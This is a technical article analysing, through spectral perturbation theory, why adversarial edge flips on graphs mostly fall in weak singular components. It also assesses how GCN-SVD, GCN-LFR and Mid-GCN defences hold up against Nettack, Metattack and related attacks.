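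The stability of the subspace spanned by the leading eigenvectors depends only on the gap at the cutoff. Before the bridge is added, the two cliques have the same leading eigenvalue, 3, so a tiny change can mix the first two eigenvectors freely. The next eigenvalue is −1, so the gap below the pair is 4, and the plane they span is much more stable. Young and Porter give the bound for the first eigenvector alone, and point out that it becomes uninformative when the two largest eigenvalues are close, as they can be in graphs with communities. They also omit the factor 2, but *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) shows by example that a general bound needs this factor if it uses only the gap of the original matrix.

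A gap that is small compared with the perturbation does not prove that the vectors will turn, since the bound is a worst case over all perturbations of the same norm. The original statement of the theorem is sharper because its numerator depends on where the flip falls. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the r leading eigenvectors, and let $P = VV^\top$ be the projector onto the space they span. The numerator that Yu and colleagues attribute to the original theorem reduces to $\|EV\|_F$, which for one flip is

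$$\|EV\|_F = \sqrt{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}.$$

The denominator is then the distance between the old leading eigenvalues and the new weak ones. For the bridge, the simpler bound limits the rotation of the leading plane to 30 degrees, and the sharper one limits it to about 12. The actual rotation is about 7 degrees.

### How much of a flip lies in the leading components

The diagonal entry $P_{ii}$ is the projection score of node i. It is the share, from 0 to 1, of the coordinate direction $e_i$ that lies in the leading space. Statisticians call it a leverage score, which *Fast approximation of matrix coherence and statistical leverage* (2011) also defines relative to a rank-r approximation, as we do here.

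Projection scores determine how a flip's energy divides between leading and weak components. Write $p_i = Pe_i$ for the projection of $e_i$. Up to sign, projecting E on both sides gives

$$PEP = p_i p_j^\top + p_j p_i^\top, \qquad \|PEP\|_F^2 = 2P_{ii}P_{jj} + 2P_{ij}^2,$$

because $p_i \cdot p_i = P_{ii}$ and $p_i \cdot p_j = P_{ij}$. The energy of E is 2, so the share inside the leading space is

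$$\frac{\|PEP\|_F^2}{\|E\|_F^2} = P_{ii}P_{jj} + P_{ij}^2.$$

Projecting on one side only keeps more:

$$\frac{\|PE\|_F^2}{\|E\|_F^2} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}.$$

The difference comes from the mixed terms, PEQ and QEP. For the bridge, both projection scores are 1/4 and $P_{ij}$ is zero, so the two-sided share is 1/16, as found earlier, and the one-sided share is 1/4.

The averages over all pairs of nodes hardly depend on the graph. The projection scores add up to r, since that is the trace of P, so the average score is r/n. For r = 10 and n = 2,485, the average one-sided share is 0.004. The squared entries of P also add up to r, which puts the average two-sided share at no more than

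$$\frac{r^2 + r}{n(n-1)} = \frac{110}{2485 \times 2484} \approx 0.00002.$$

A randomly chosen flip therefore has about 99.2% of its energy in QEQ, the part entirely among the weak components, and nearly all the rest in the mixed terms. The most general explanation of this asymmetry is that the strong components cover only ten of 2,485 directions, so an edge between two arbitrary nodes usually overlaps little with them.

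The calculation is the same whether or not the edge changes come from an attack. Random noise, harmless new citations and most of Nettack's choices would all produce the same division of energy. A perturbation that lies mostly in the weak components is therefore poor evidence of an attack. To produce a different division, an attacker needs unusual pairs of nodes or many flips that reinforce each other.

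### Hubs and dense cores

The average projection score is small, but a few nodes can have scores near 1. Their degree gives an upper limit. Shah, Beutel and colleagues (2014), in *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox*, designed a detector for fraudulent followers that compares each account's degree with its reconstructed degree, the sum of squares in its row of the rank-r approximation. For a symmetric A this is

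$$\sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k^2\, v_k(i)^2 \le d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the degree of node i. The reconstruction can't exceed the true degree because it leaves out nonnegative terms. Every $\sigma_k$ in the sum is at least $\sigma_r$, so

$$P_{ii} \le \frac{d_i}{\sigma_r^2}.$$

*Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for the largest score when r is the full rank of the matrix. In the two-clique graph without its bridge, every node has degree 3 and $\sigma_2 = 3$, so the bound is 1/3, while the true score is 1/4. A node with few edges can have a high score only if $\sigma_r$ is also small.

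A hub, a node with far more edges than average, can reach the limit. If d nodes link only to a hub, the resulting star has two nonzero eigenvalues, $\sqrt{d}$ and $-\sqrt{d}$, and half of the squared weight of each corresponding eigenvector is on the hub. If both components are among the leading ones, the hub's projection score is 1.

Real hubs belong to a larger graph. Martin, Zhang and Newman (2014), in *Localization and centrality in networks*, analysed a hub of expected degree d in a random graph of mean degree c. They found that it creates an eigenvalue of

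$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{d-c}}$$

and that the hub holds a share $(d-2c)/(2d-2c)$ of its eigenvector's squared weight. With d = 70 and c = 10, the eigenvalue is 9.0 and the share is 0.42. The hub also creates a negative eigenvalue, which by the symmetry of their equations has the same size. If both are among the leading components, the hub's projection score is about 0.83. An edge between two such hubs would have at least 69% of its energy in the leading space, compared with an average of 0.002% for pairs in general.

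One hub is enough to make the mixed terms large. An edge from this hub to an ordinary node has very little energy in PEP, because the ordinary node's score is close to zero, but the edge's one-sided share is about 0.42. The edge adds a neighbour to the hub's star, so it mainly tilts the hub's eigenvectors towards that neighbour.

Nadakuditi and Newman (2012), in *Spectra of random graphs with arbitrary expected degrees*, showed that this pattern is general. Hubs produce isolated eigenvalues outside the main band, with eigenvectors concentrated around the hubs. A dense core can have the same effect. For graphs whose degrees follow a power law with exponent γ, Pastor-Satorras and Castellano (2015), in *Distinct types of eigenvector localization in networks*, found that the leading eigenvector concentrates on the largest hub when γ is above 5/2 and on the innermost core when γ is below 5/2.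 The innermost core is the set of nodes left after repeatedly removing those with the fewest connections.

Mujkanovic and colleagues note that the eigenvectors of A usually have a few large entries, so changes along those directions will most likely pass through a low-rank approximation. Their attack on GCN-SVD uses this.

### The star and the degree threshold

Entezari and colleagues instead attributed the asymmetry to the small number of nodes that Nettack touches, and turned this idea into a condition on the target's degree.

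If Nettack spends its whole budget of d + 2 flips on the edges of a target with degree d, the perturbation is a star. Its largest singular value is $\sqrt{d+2}$, a result they took from Shah and colleagues. A rank-r approximation discards singular values below $\sigma_r$, so they concluded that the perturbation disappears if

$$\sqrt{d+2} < \sigma_r, \quad \text{that is,} \quad d < \sigma_r^2 - 2.$$

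To estimate how many nodes fail this condition, Entezari and colleagues fitted a power law to each graph's degrees and computed the probability that a degree is at least $\sigma_{10}^2$, leaving out the 2. This probability was 0.0013 on CiteSeer, 0.0019 on Cora-ML and 0.0037 on PolBlogs, or at most about five nodes in each graph. By this reasoning, a rank-10 approximation should remove nearly every Nettack perturbation. A larger r would remove fewer, because $\sigma_r$ falls as r grows.

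The weak step in this argument is the comparison of $\sqrt{d+2}$ with $\sigma_r$, which assumes that the singular values of A + E are those of A and those of E combined in one list. This is correct if the attack forms a separate piece of the graph, as Shah and colleagues assumed when they studied fake accounts that follow paying customers. The fiftieth singular value of a large Twitter graph was 960, so a fraudster could make 960 accounts follow 960 others without appearing in any of the top 50 components. Nettack's star attaches to a node that already has edges, so the assumption doesn't hold, and in general the spectra of two matrices are not enough to determine the spectrum of their sum, as Nadakuditi and Newman explain.

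The bridge is a simple counterexample. Its singular value is 1 and the cutoff at r = 2 is about 3, so the condition predicts that the rank-2 approximation will remove it. But the bridge's entry in that approximation is 0.36, while without the bridge it would be zero. A first-order calculation accounts for most of this. Adding E changes the rank-r approximation by approximately PEP plus the mixed terms, with the part that links leading component k to weak component l multiplied by

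$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k - \lambda_l}.$$

For the bridge, this factor is 3/4, so the mixed terms contribute 3/4 of 6/16 to the entry. PEP contributes another 1/16, for a total of 0.34. Most of what survives of the bridge therefore comes from the mixed terms, which a comparison of singular values leaves out.

An attack can also raise an existing weak component above the cutoff. For example, if a target has ten neighbours with no other edges, and a defence keeps only components with singular values above 4, the defence discards the clean star, whose singular value is $\sqrt{10} = 3.2$. If the attacker connects the target to 12 isolated nodes, the perturbation alone has a singular value of $\sqrt{12} = 3.5$, and the condition is satisfied because 10 is less than 14. But the target now has 22 edges and its star has a singular value of 4.7, so the defence keeps the star, including all 12 of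 the attacker's edges. If the new neighbours have edges of their own, then by the formula of Martin and colleagues the eigenvalue is higher than the square root of the degree.

Random matrix theory has a more exact version of the threshold idea. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (2009) proves that an added low-rank matrix changes the extreme eigenvalues of a large random matrix only if its own eigenvalues exceed a critical value. This value can be well below the random matrix's largest eigenvalue, and is exactly half of it for the two-community graphs in *Graph spectra and the detectability of community structure in networks* (Nadakuditi and Newman, 2012). A perturbation with no special relation to the rest of the matrix can therefore appear above the weak components even when its own singular value is smaller than theirs.

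Entezari and colleagues' condition is best treated as a heuristic. It usually gives the right answer for a single flip between two ordinary nodes, though for the wrong reason. With projection scores of 0.004 and a large enough gap, the flip's entry falls from 1 to roughly 0.008 in the first-order calculation. The condition is least reliable for targets with high projection scores and for flips that reinforce existing structure.

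### Many flips that push the same way

The energy share for one flip may not hold for a whole attack, because the parts of different flips that lie in the leading space can add up, as they do for genuine edges. In the two separate cliques, each edge alone has only 1/8 of its energy in the two leading components, but the 12 edges together have 3/4 of theirs there because each contributes to the same pattern.

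An attacker can produce the same effect by repeatedly joining two communities. Take a random graph of 200 nodes in two equal blocks, with an edge probability of 0.1 within each block and 0.01 between them. It has about 1,090 edges, of which 100 run between the blocks. Replacing each entry of A with its probability gives a matrix with only two nonzero eigenvalues:

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{c_{in} + c_{out}}{2} = 11, \qquad \lambda_2 = \frac{c_{in} - c_{out}}{2} = 9,$$

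where $c_{in} = 20$ and $c_{out} = 2$ are the two probabilities multiplied by n. The first eigenvector is constant. The second is positive on one block and negative on the other, so it is the one that separates the communities.

Now let an attacker add 55 edges between the blocks at random, a budget of 5%. Each one changes $\lambda_2$ by $2v_2(i)v_2(j) = -2/200$, so together they lower it from 9 to 8.45. They also raise $\lambda_1$ from 11 to 11.55. The energy of the attack is 110. Projecting it onto the two leading vectors spreads the 55 edges evenly over the 10,000 pairs of nodes in different blocks, which leaves an energy of

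$$2 \times 10{,}000 \times \left(\frac{55}{10{,}000}\right)^2 = 0.605,$$

or 0.55% of the total. This is 55 times the share of one such edge on its own. It is still a very small share, and yet the component that separates the communities has lost 6% of its strength.

Sampling a graph from these probabilities adds randomness, which creates a band of weak eigenvalues and raises the leading ones. Nadakuditi and Newman derived formulas for the band and the leading eigenvalues in the limit of large graphs. The table applies their formulas to the example.

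| | Clean | 55 edges added | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest eigenvalue | 12.00 | 12.55 | +0.55 |
| Second eigenvalue | 10.22 | 9.82 | −0.40 |
| Edge of the weak band | 6.63 | 6.80 | +0.17 |
| Nodes that the community eigenvector misplaces | 0.6% | 1.1% | +0.5 points |

Here the two leading singular values change by about 4 to 5%, while the weak band widens by 2.5%. The leading values change more in both absolute and relative terms, so the usual asymmetry is absent. Nearly all the energy is outside the leading space, but it is spread across 198 components.

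Enlarging the graph at a fixed average degree can make the energy share as small as one likes without reducing the shift in the second eigenvalue. In a graph of 2,000 nodes with the same average degree, a 5% budget is 550 edges. These edges lower $\lambda_2$ by the same 0.55, but only 0.055% of their energy lies in the two leading components. In general, when every added edge runs between the blocks, the shift equals the average degree times the budget as a share of all edges, so it does not depend on the number of nodes.

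In this example, the harm is modest at a 5% budget but total with 500 added edges, which bring the edge probability between blocks to 0.06 and move the second eigenvalue into the weak band. In large graphs of this kind, the community eigenvector then does no better than guessing, and Nadakuditi and Newman argue that no other efficient method that uses only the graph can do better. Even then, only 5% of the attack's energy is in the two original leading components, or 0.5% in a graph ten times as large. An attack can do serious harm with so small a share because the leading space has few directions, and a small change along one of them can remove what a classifier needs. A GCN also uses labels and node features, so its accuracy may not collapse at the same point.

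Real attacks probably lie between this case and random flips. Metattack mostly adds edges between classes, but it chooses them for their effect on a trained model, and in a graph with six or seven classes the flips can follow more than one pattern. If the flips favour no particular pair of communities, their effects on individual eigenvectors partly cancel.

### Why edges between communities raise the rank

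Jin and colleagues argue that links between communities can greatly increase the rank of a sparse graph's adjacency matrix and enlarge its singular values. An idealised graph shows why the rank increases. If every node in the two separate cliques also has a link to itself, each eigenvalue rises by 1 and all the nodes in a clique have identical rows. The matrix then has only two distinct rows, so its rank is 2, and its singular values are 4, 4 and six zeros. Adding the bridge makes the rows of its two end nodes different from all the others. This raises the rank to 4 and changes the singular values to 4.30, 3.79, 0.79, 0.70 and four zeros.

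The rank rises because the bridge breaks a pattern, and deleting a genuine edge can also break one. Removing one link between two different nodes of a clique raises the rank from 2 to 4, and restoring it lowers the rank again. An edge that completes a community's pattern can therefore reduce the rank, but an edge between communities that rarely link to each other almost never fits a pattern. The result of Jin and colleagues' edge-removal test is consistent with this.

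Real communities are much less regular. A single flip can raise the rank by at most 2, but Metattack's 253 flips on Cora raised it by only 71. Many of those flips must have involved nodes whose rows were already independent of the others, where a new edge does not change the rank.

The claim about larger singular values holds for their sum but not for each one. In the idealised graph, the bridge lowers one of the two leading values from 4 to 3.79, and in the two-block graph the second eigenvalue falls as the number of cross edges grows. Böttcher and colleagues studied this on random graphs with two equal communities, replacing edges within the communities with edges between them while keeping the average degree fixed. In graphs of 1,000 nodes with an average degree of 50, the nuclear norm, which they call the graph energy, rose as the communities became more mixed, while the second-largest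 eigenvalue fell until it merged into the weak band.

Fixing the number of edges also fixes the sum of the squared singular values, so any squared weight that the second component loses must go to other components. Taking one unit of squared weight from a component with a singular value of 10 lowers the sum of the singular values by about 0.05, and adding it to a component with a singular value of 3 raises the sum by about 0.16. The sum therefore grows as weight moves from a leading component to weak ones. Böttcher and colleagues' formulas matched their simulations at average degrees of 20 and 50 but deviated noticeably at 5, which is close to the average degree of the citation graphs that most attacks use.

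## Does the asymmetry also hold in the matrix a graph network uses?

A GCN multiplies features by $\hat{A}$, which is A with self-links added and entries scaled by degree. The scaling changes the order of the singular components, the weight of an edge flip and how the largest singular value behaves.

### Normalisation and frequency

Most of the theory leaves out the self-links. With D as the diagonal matrix of node degrees, it works with

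$$N = D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}, \qquad L = I - N.$$

N is the normalised adjacency matrix and L is the normalised Laplacian. They have the same eigenvectors. An eigenvalue μ of N lies between −1 and 1, and the matching eigenvalue of L is 1 − μ, which lies between 0 and 2. This second number is the component's frequency. For a unit eigenvector v,

$$1 - \mu = \sum_{\text{edges } (i,j)} \left(\frac{v(i)}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{v(j)}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right)^2,$$

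so a low-frequency vector has similar values at the two ends of most edges, after scaling by degree, and a high-frequency vector has very different ones.

Kipf and Welling derived the GCN from the filter I + N, which multiplies a component of frequency f by 2 − f and so favours low frequencies. They replaced the filter with $\hat{A}$ because the eigenvalues of I + N can be as large as 2, and repeated multiplication can then make the numbers grow exponentially.

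Singular values don't depend on the sign of μ, so the leading singular components of N come from both ends of the frequency range, and the weak ones come from the middle, near frequency 1. The two-clique graph with its bridge shows the difference.

| Shape of the vector | Eigenvalue of A | Eigenvalue of N | Frequency | Eigenvalue of $\hat{A}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same sign everywhere | 3.30 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
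| One clique against the other | 2.79 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| The two bridge nodes against each other | −1.79 | −0.47 | 1.47 | −0.16 |
| Contrasts within a clique (four) | −1.00 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Each bridge node against its own clique | −0.30 | −0.08 | 1.08 | 0.15 |

The component that describes the bridge has the third-largest singular value in A and N and the highest frequency, so a rank-3 approximation would keep it, but a filter that keeps the three lowest frequencies would drop it. The self-links in $\hat{A}$ reduce this difference between ordering by singular value and ordering by frequency, because they pull the negative eigenvalues towards zero. Two rounds of averaging with $\hat{A}$ multiply the component that separates the cliques by 0.84 and every later one in the table by less than 0.03, so on this graph a GCN damps the weak components even without a defence.

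Adding the bridge also produces the asymmetry in $\hat{A}$. Without the bridge, the singular values are 1, 1 and six zeros. Adding it lowers one of the 1s to 0.91 and raises two of the zeros to 0.16 and 0.15.

But the largest singular value would have stayed at 1 whatever the attacker did, because the largest eigenvalue of $\hat{A}$ is exactly 1 for any connected graph. That it didn't change under attack is therefore no evidence of robustness. Mafi and colleagues use the fact that the entries of the corresponding eigenvector are proportional to the square roots of the node degrees, counting self-links. Their theorem concerns changes to node features, and they leave edge changes open.

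The two-block graph of 200 nodes is again an exception to the asymmetry, because the second component, which a classifier needs most, changes much more than the weak ones. Replacing each entry of A with its probability and dividing by the average degree gives a second eigenvalue of 18/22, or 0.82. After the attacker adds 55 edges between the blocks, it is 0.73. This 11% fall is larger than the 6% fall in A because the new edges also raise the degrees by which normalisation divides. On the same approximation, the weak band shrinks slightly, from 0.60 to 0.59.

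### Why a flip between hubs weighs less

In A, every flip changes two entries by 1. In N, a new edge between i and j has the entry $1/\sqrt{d'_i d'_j}$, where the dashes mark degrees after the flip. Because the degrees of i and j have changed, the entries for their other edges change too. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, give an exact expression for the total change in a node's row. For one added edge it is

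$$\sum_k |N'_{ik} - N_{ik}| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d'_i d'_j}} + \sum_{k \text{ old neighbour of } i} \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_k}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{d'_i d_k}}\right).$$

The table gives this value for three new edges, assuming all the old neighbours have degree 4. In A, the row change would be 1 for each edge.

| Degrees before the flip | New entry in N | Larger of the two row changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
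| 2 and 2 | 0.333 | 0.46 |
| 2 and 99 | 0.058 | 0.19 |
| 99 and 99 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

The spectral norm of the change lies between the size of the new entry and the largest row change. The edge between the two low-degree nodes therefore changes N at least nine times as much as the edge between the hubs. Normalisation gives the least weight to edges between hubs, which had the most energy in the leading components of A.

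Kenlay and colleagues also prove that K rounds of averaging change by at most K times the spectral norm of the change in the normalised matrix. They conclude that a filter is stable if the flipped edges join high-degree nodes and do not cluster around any one node. Nettack's flips at a single low-degree target meet neither condition. But these results limit only the total change and do not distinguish between frequencies.

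### Are low frequencies safer than high ones?

In *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021), Chang, Rong and colleagues compared the two ends of the frequency range. They started from the observation, which they illustrated on a toy graph, that attacks tend to change the low-frequency eigenvalues of N less than the high-frequency ones. This differs from spectral asymmetry, because the leading singular components come from both ends of the range. They also describe GCN-SVD, the low-rank defence of Entezari and colleagues, as keeping the top low-frequency components, but a truncated SVD also keeps components with large negative eigenvalues, which are high-frequency.

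Their analysis rests on a formula for the effect of one flip on an eigenvalue μ:

$$\Delta\mu \approx s\left[\,2u(i)u(j) - \mu\left(u(i)^2 + u(j)^2\right)\right].$$

The first term has the same form as the one for A. The second comes from the change in degrees. The formula is correct to first order if $u(i) = v(i)/\sqrt{d_i}$, but Chang and colleagues state it as exact and use the entries of the unit eigenvector v directly. Their version therefore wrongly predicts that the largest eigenvalue, which always equals 1, will change whenever the flip joins nodes of different degrees.

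With the degrees restored, the formula explains why some low frequencies are fragile. Suppose a component separates two communities, with u = c on one and u = −c on the other. Adding an edge within a community changes μ by $2c^2(1-\mu)$, and adding one between them changes it by $-2c^2(1+\mu)$. If μ is 0.9, the second change is 19 times as large in magnitude as the first. The components that describe communities most clearly are therefore much more sensitive to edges added between communities than to edges added within them, which barely affect them. Metattack and DICE mostly add edges between classes, which in citation graphs often means between communities.

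Chang and colleagues express this as a robust interval. Let a be a high-frequency component and b a low-frequency one, and for each write $c = u(i)^2 + u(j)^2$ and $q = 2u(i)u(j)$. For a given flip, their theorem states that $\mu_a$ changes more than $\mu_b$ if

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{q_b - q_a + c_a\mu_a}{c_b}\right) < \mu_b < \min\left(\frac{q_b + q_a - c_a\mu_a}{c_b},\ 1\right).$$

The interval comes from rearranging the inequality $|\Delta\mu_b| < |\Delta\mu_a|$. Without the cut-offs at 0 and 1, its centre is $q_b/c_b$, which is 1 if the two end nodes have equal values in the low-frequency vector and −1 if they have opposite values. For an edge between communities, the centre is therefore far from the eigenvalue, and $\mu_b$ lies in the interval only if the high-frequency eigenvalue changes a lot. The theorem gives the condition under which the low-frequency eigenvalue changes less, but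 it can't show that this condition usually holds.

The proof also assumes that N has a full set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors with no negative entries, which is impossible for a graph with an edge. Two non-negative vectors are perpendicular only if they are never both nonzero at the same node, so n such vectors would have one nonzero entry each, and N would be diagonal. For one flip, using the absolute value of $\Delta\mu_a$ for the width of the interval fixes the problem. The extension to many flips is less secure. It takes the tightest limits over all the flips, which narrows the interval, and it covers only attacks that solely add edges or solely delete them. Without the assumption, the shifts of a high-frequency eigenvalue under different flips can also cancel out.

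Chang and colleagues checked how often low frequencies fall in the interval after one-edge attacks on 40 target nodes in each of five graphs, counting a quarter of the eigenvalues as low-frequency. On average, only about 40% of the low frequencies were inside the interval, so most of those tested lacked the guarantee.

*On the Stability of Low Pass Graph Filter* (2021) gives a result more favourable to low frequencies. It proves that in large random graphs with sufficiently distinct communities, a filter that strongly suppresses frequencies above a cutoff of about 1/2 changes little even after many edge rewirings. The filter I + N has no such cutoff, since its weight 2 − f falls gradually as the frequency f rises.

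### A defence that learns which low frequencies to trust

Computing the robust interval requires knowing the attacker's flips, so Chang and colleagues built a defence, GCN-LFR, designed to learn it. They train two networks with shared weights. One is an ordinary GCN on the attacked graph. The other replaces $\hat{A}$ with $U F U^\top$, where U contains the k lowest-frequency eigenvectors of the attacked graph and F is a diagonal matrix of k learned numbers. Each training step updates one of the two networks, chosen at random. Only the ordinary GCN makes predictions, so the defence adds no computation at that stage, but the predictions still use the whole attacked matrix.

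The table gives accuracy with a GCN as the protected model. For Nettack, it covers only target nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Graph | No defence | GCN-SVD | GCN-LFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nettack, one flip | Cora | 35.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Nettack, one flip | CiteSeer | 42.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Nettack, one flip | PubMed | 45.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
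| Metattack | Cora | 70.1% | 71.7% | 77.7% |
| Metattack | CiteSeer | 65.7% | 66.4% | 69.0% |
| Metattack | PubMed | 80.7% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

GCN-LFR performed better than using no defence in every case, but GCN-SVD did better than GCN-LFR against Nettack on CiteSeer, which contradicts the paper's claim that GCN-LFR consistently wins. The attacks were designed without knowledge of the defence.

An ablation casts doubt on the explanation. When Chang and colleagues replaced the learned numbers in F with the attacked graph's own low-frequency eigenvalues, accuracy under a global attack fell below that of the undefended GCN on all five graphs. On Cora it was 72.6%, against 77.1% for the GCN and 79.1% for the full method. Training on low frequencies therefore gave robustness only when the network could reweight them. Chang and colleagues report that the learned numbers fall in the robust interval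 more often than the original eigenvalues do, but a flexible extra network may also help simply by regularising the shared weights.

### The case for middle frequencies

*Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the reverse of spectral asymmetry. It compares eigenvalues before and after Metattack on Cora and CiteSeer and finds that those in the middle of the frequency range changed least. These middle frequencies correspond to the weak singular components of N.

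Part of the disagreement probably comes from the many eigenvalues that are exactly zero. N has the same rank as A when every node has an edge, so the 2,485-node version of Cora has 293 zero eigenvalues when clean and 222 after Metattack with a 5% budget. On a plot sorted by size, most of these would appear as a flat stretch at frequency 1 that the attack doesn't change, with the 71 that moved away from zero showing as shifts on either side.

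The theoretical support is weaker. Huang and colleagues prove that a flip changes middle-frequency eigenvalues less on average, but they take the eigenvalue formula from Chang and colleagues with its missing degrees, and they average over the existing edges. With the degrees restored, the sum over existing edges is

$$\sum_{\text{edges}} \left[2u(i)u(j) - \mu\left(u(i)^2 + u(j)^2\right)\right] = u^\top A u - \mu\, u^\top D u = 0$$

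for every eigenvalue. To first order, deleting a random edge therefore has no average effect at any frequency. Even a correct average of this kind would describe random deletions, whereas Metattack mostly adds edges and chooses them for their harm. Huang and colleagues also report that the rank of A² grows more slowly under attack than the rank of A. For a symmetric matrix the two ranks are always equal, so the difference must come from rounding or from how they built A².

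Their model, Mid-GCN, replaces the GCN's averaging with the filter

$$(\alpha I - N)(I + N),$$

which multiplies a component of frequency f by (α − 1 + f)(2 − f). At α = 1 this equals $1 - \mu^2$, so the filter removes the strongest singular components of N and keeps the weakest at full strength, the opposite of a low-rank defence. But Huang and colleagues did not use α = 1 on any of their graphs.

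| α | Graphs | Weight at frequency 0 | At frequency 1 | At frequency 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | CiteSeer, GitHub | −0.9 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Cora | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | PolBlogs, Cora-ML | −1.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | Film | 2 | 2 | 0 |

For every α below 1, the filter gives its largest absolute weight to the lowest frequency. Under Metattack at 10%, accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer was stable for every α from 0 to 0.7. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence for middle and high frequencies, but at α = 0 the weight is −2 at frequency 0, zero at frequency 1, and at most 0.25 at higher frequencies. Their experiment therefore suggests that the middle band does not make the model robust.

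Mid-GCN was quite robust by the standards of 2023. On Cora with a 25% Metattack budget, it reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for Pro-GNN, 52.1% for GCN-SVD and 47.5% for an undefended GCN. Its filter expands to $\alpha I - (1-\alpha)N - N^2$. For α between 0 and 1, a node's own features enter with the opposite sign from its neighbours' features, so the model can tell them apart, which may help when the attacker has chosen the neighbours.

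### An attack on the spectrum itself

If damage to a GCN comes from changes in the Laplacian's eigenvalues, an attacker should do well by maximising those changes. Lin, Blaser and Wang (2021), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, tested this idea. Their attack, SPAC, maximises

$$\sqrt{\sum_k \left(\lambda_k(L') - \lambda_k(L)\right)^2}$$

by projected gradient steps, without using labels or a trained model. The table gives a GCN's error rate on Cora with a 5% budget. In the combined attacks, Lin and colleagues added the spectral distance to the objective of an existing attack.

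| Attack | Evasion | Poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Random flips | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| DICE | 20.5% | 20.7% |
| SPAC | 22.0% | 22.2% |
| Projected gradient | 23.7% | – |
| Projected gradient with spectral distance | 25.5% | – |
| Metattack | – | 42.7% |
| Metattack with spectral distance | – | 48.9% |

Changing the spectrum as much as possible did more harm than random flips, and more than DICE on this graph, but far less than Metattack. Adding this objective to another attack usually made that attack stronger, although it slightly weakened Metattack on PolBlogs. The size of the spectral change is therefore a poor predictor of harm on its own. One reason is that spectral distance ignores eigenvectors, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the 12-flip swap in the two-clique graph has a spectral distance of zero but still moves two nodes to the wrong community.

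A version of SPAC that needs less computation measures the distance over only the 128 lowest and 64 highest of the 2,708 frequencies on Cora. It raised the error rate to 21.2% in evasion and 21.5% in poisoning, almost as much as the full version. An attacker can thus do most of SPAC's damage by targeting the two ends of the frequency range, which contain the leading singular components of N.

### Harm also depends on the node features

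A GCN's output depends on the product of the matrix and the features, so the same change to the matrix can matter a great deal for one set of features and hardly at all for another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, made this precise. Treat each feature as a random vector x with one value per node, and let K be the matrix whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the average of x(i)x(j). If an attack changes a filter by the matrix E, the expected squared change in the output is exactly

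$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Ex\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(E K E^\top).$$

When the filter is A and the features at different nodes are uncorrelated with variance 1, the expected squared change in the output equals the energy of the perturbation, which is the same for every flip. If the feature covariance K is instead the projector P onto the leading space, so that the features are random mixtures of the leading vectors, flipping the pair (i, j) gives an expected squared change of $P_{ii} + P_{jj}$. In both cases, the average over all pairs, divided by the total energy of the features, is 2/n. So features in the leading components are not protected merely because a typical flip lies almost entirely in the weak ones. The flip moves part of these features out of the leading space through the mixed terms.

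Correlations also make some combinations of flips worse than others. Suppose an attacker adds edges from node u to v and v′. With features of variance 1, the expected change is $4 + 2K_{vv'}$, which is 5 if the features of v and v′ have a correlation of 0.5 and 4 if they are uncorrelated. If the attacker adds one edge and deletes the other, the last term changes sign. The most effective attack on u therefore adds neighbours that resemble each other and deletes neighbours that differ from the added ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that DICE does roughly this when features follow the communities.

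For a GCN with several layers, they proved only an upper bound, which combines this expression with the spectral norm of E. They then built an attack that maximises the expression for a single filter. On MUTAG, a set of small molecular graphs, flipping 5% of the edges lowered a GCN's accuracy from 70.0% to 42.9%, while random flips did not lower it. On Cora, 1,000 flips, equal to nearly a fifth of its edges, lowered accuracy only from 80.1% to 77.9%, while random flips lowered it to 78.3%. The attack changed the GCN's outputs on Cora 14% more than random flips did, but it ignores the labels, and a large change in a node's output does not reduce accuracy if the correct class still has the highest score.

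## How well does rebuilding the graph from its leading components protect a classifier?

Judging a defence that discards the weak components requires training a classifier with it and attacking the result, because changes in a matrix do not translate directly into changes in accuracy. Researchers have done this since 2020 with GCN-SVD, the method of Entezari and colleagues, which some papers call GNN-SVD or SVD-GCN. It recovers much of the accuracy that a GCN loses to Nettack. Against other attacks, the results range from almost complete protection to lower accuracy than with no defence.

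### The algorithm

The defender receives an adjacency matrix A' and a feature matrix X' without knowing which entries the attacker changed. GCN-SVD then works as follows:

1. Compute the r leading singular components of A', and do the same for X'.
2. Rebuild each matrix from these components alone, which gives the rank-r approximations $A'_r$ and $X'_r$.
3. Train a new GCN on $A'_r$ and $X'_r$. The GCN adds self-links and normalises as usual, with the row sums of $A'_r$ in place of node degrees.

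The first two steps use no labels and do not identify the attacker's edges. Every edge, genuine or not, keeps only the weight it gets from the leading components, and pairs of nodes that had no edge gain small weights.

In the original defence, Entezari and colleagues truncated both the adjacency matrix and the feature matrix, and settled on 10 components. The code libraries GRB and GreatX truncate only the adjacency matrix and keep 50 components by default. Results published under the same name can therefore come from noticeably different defences.

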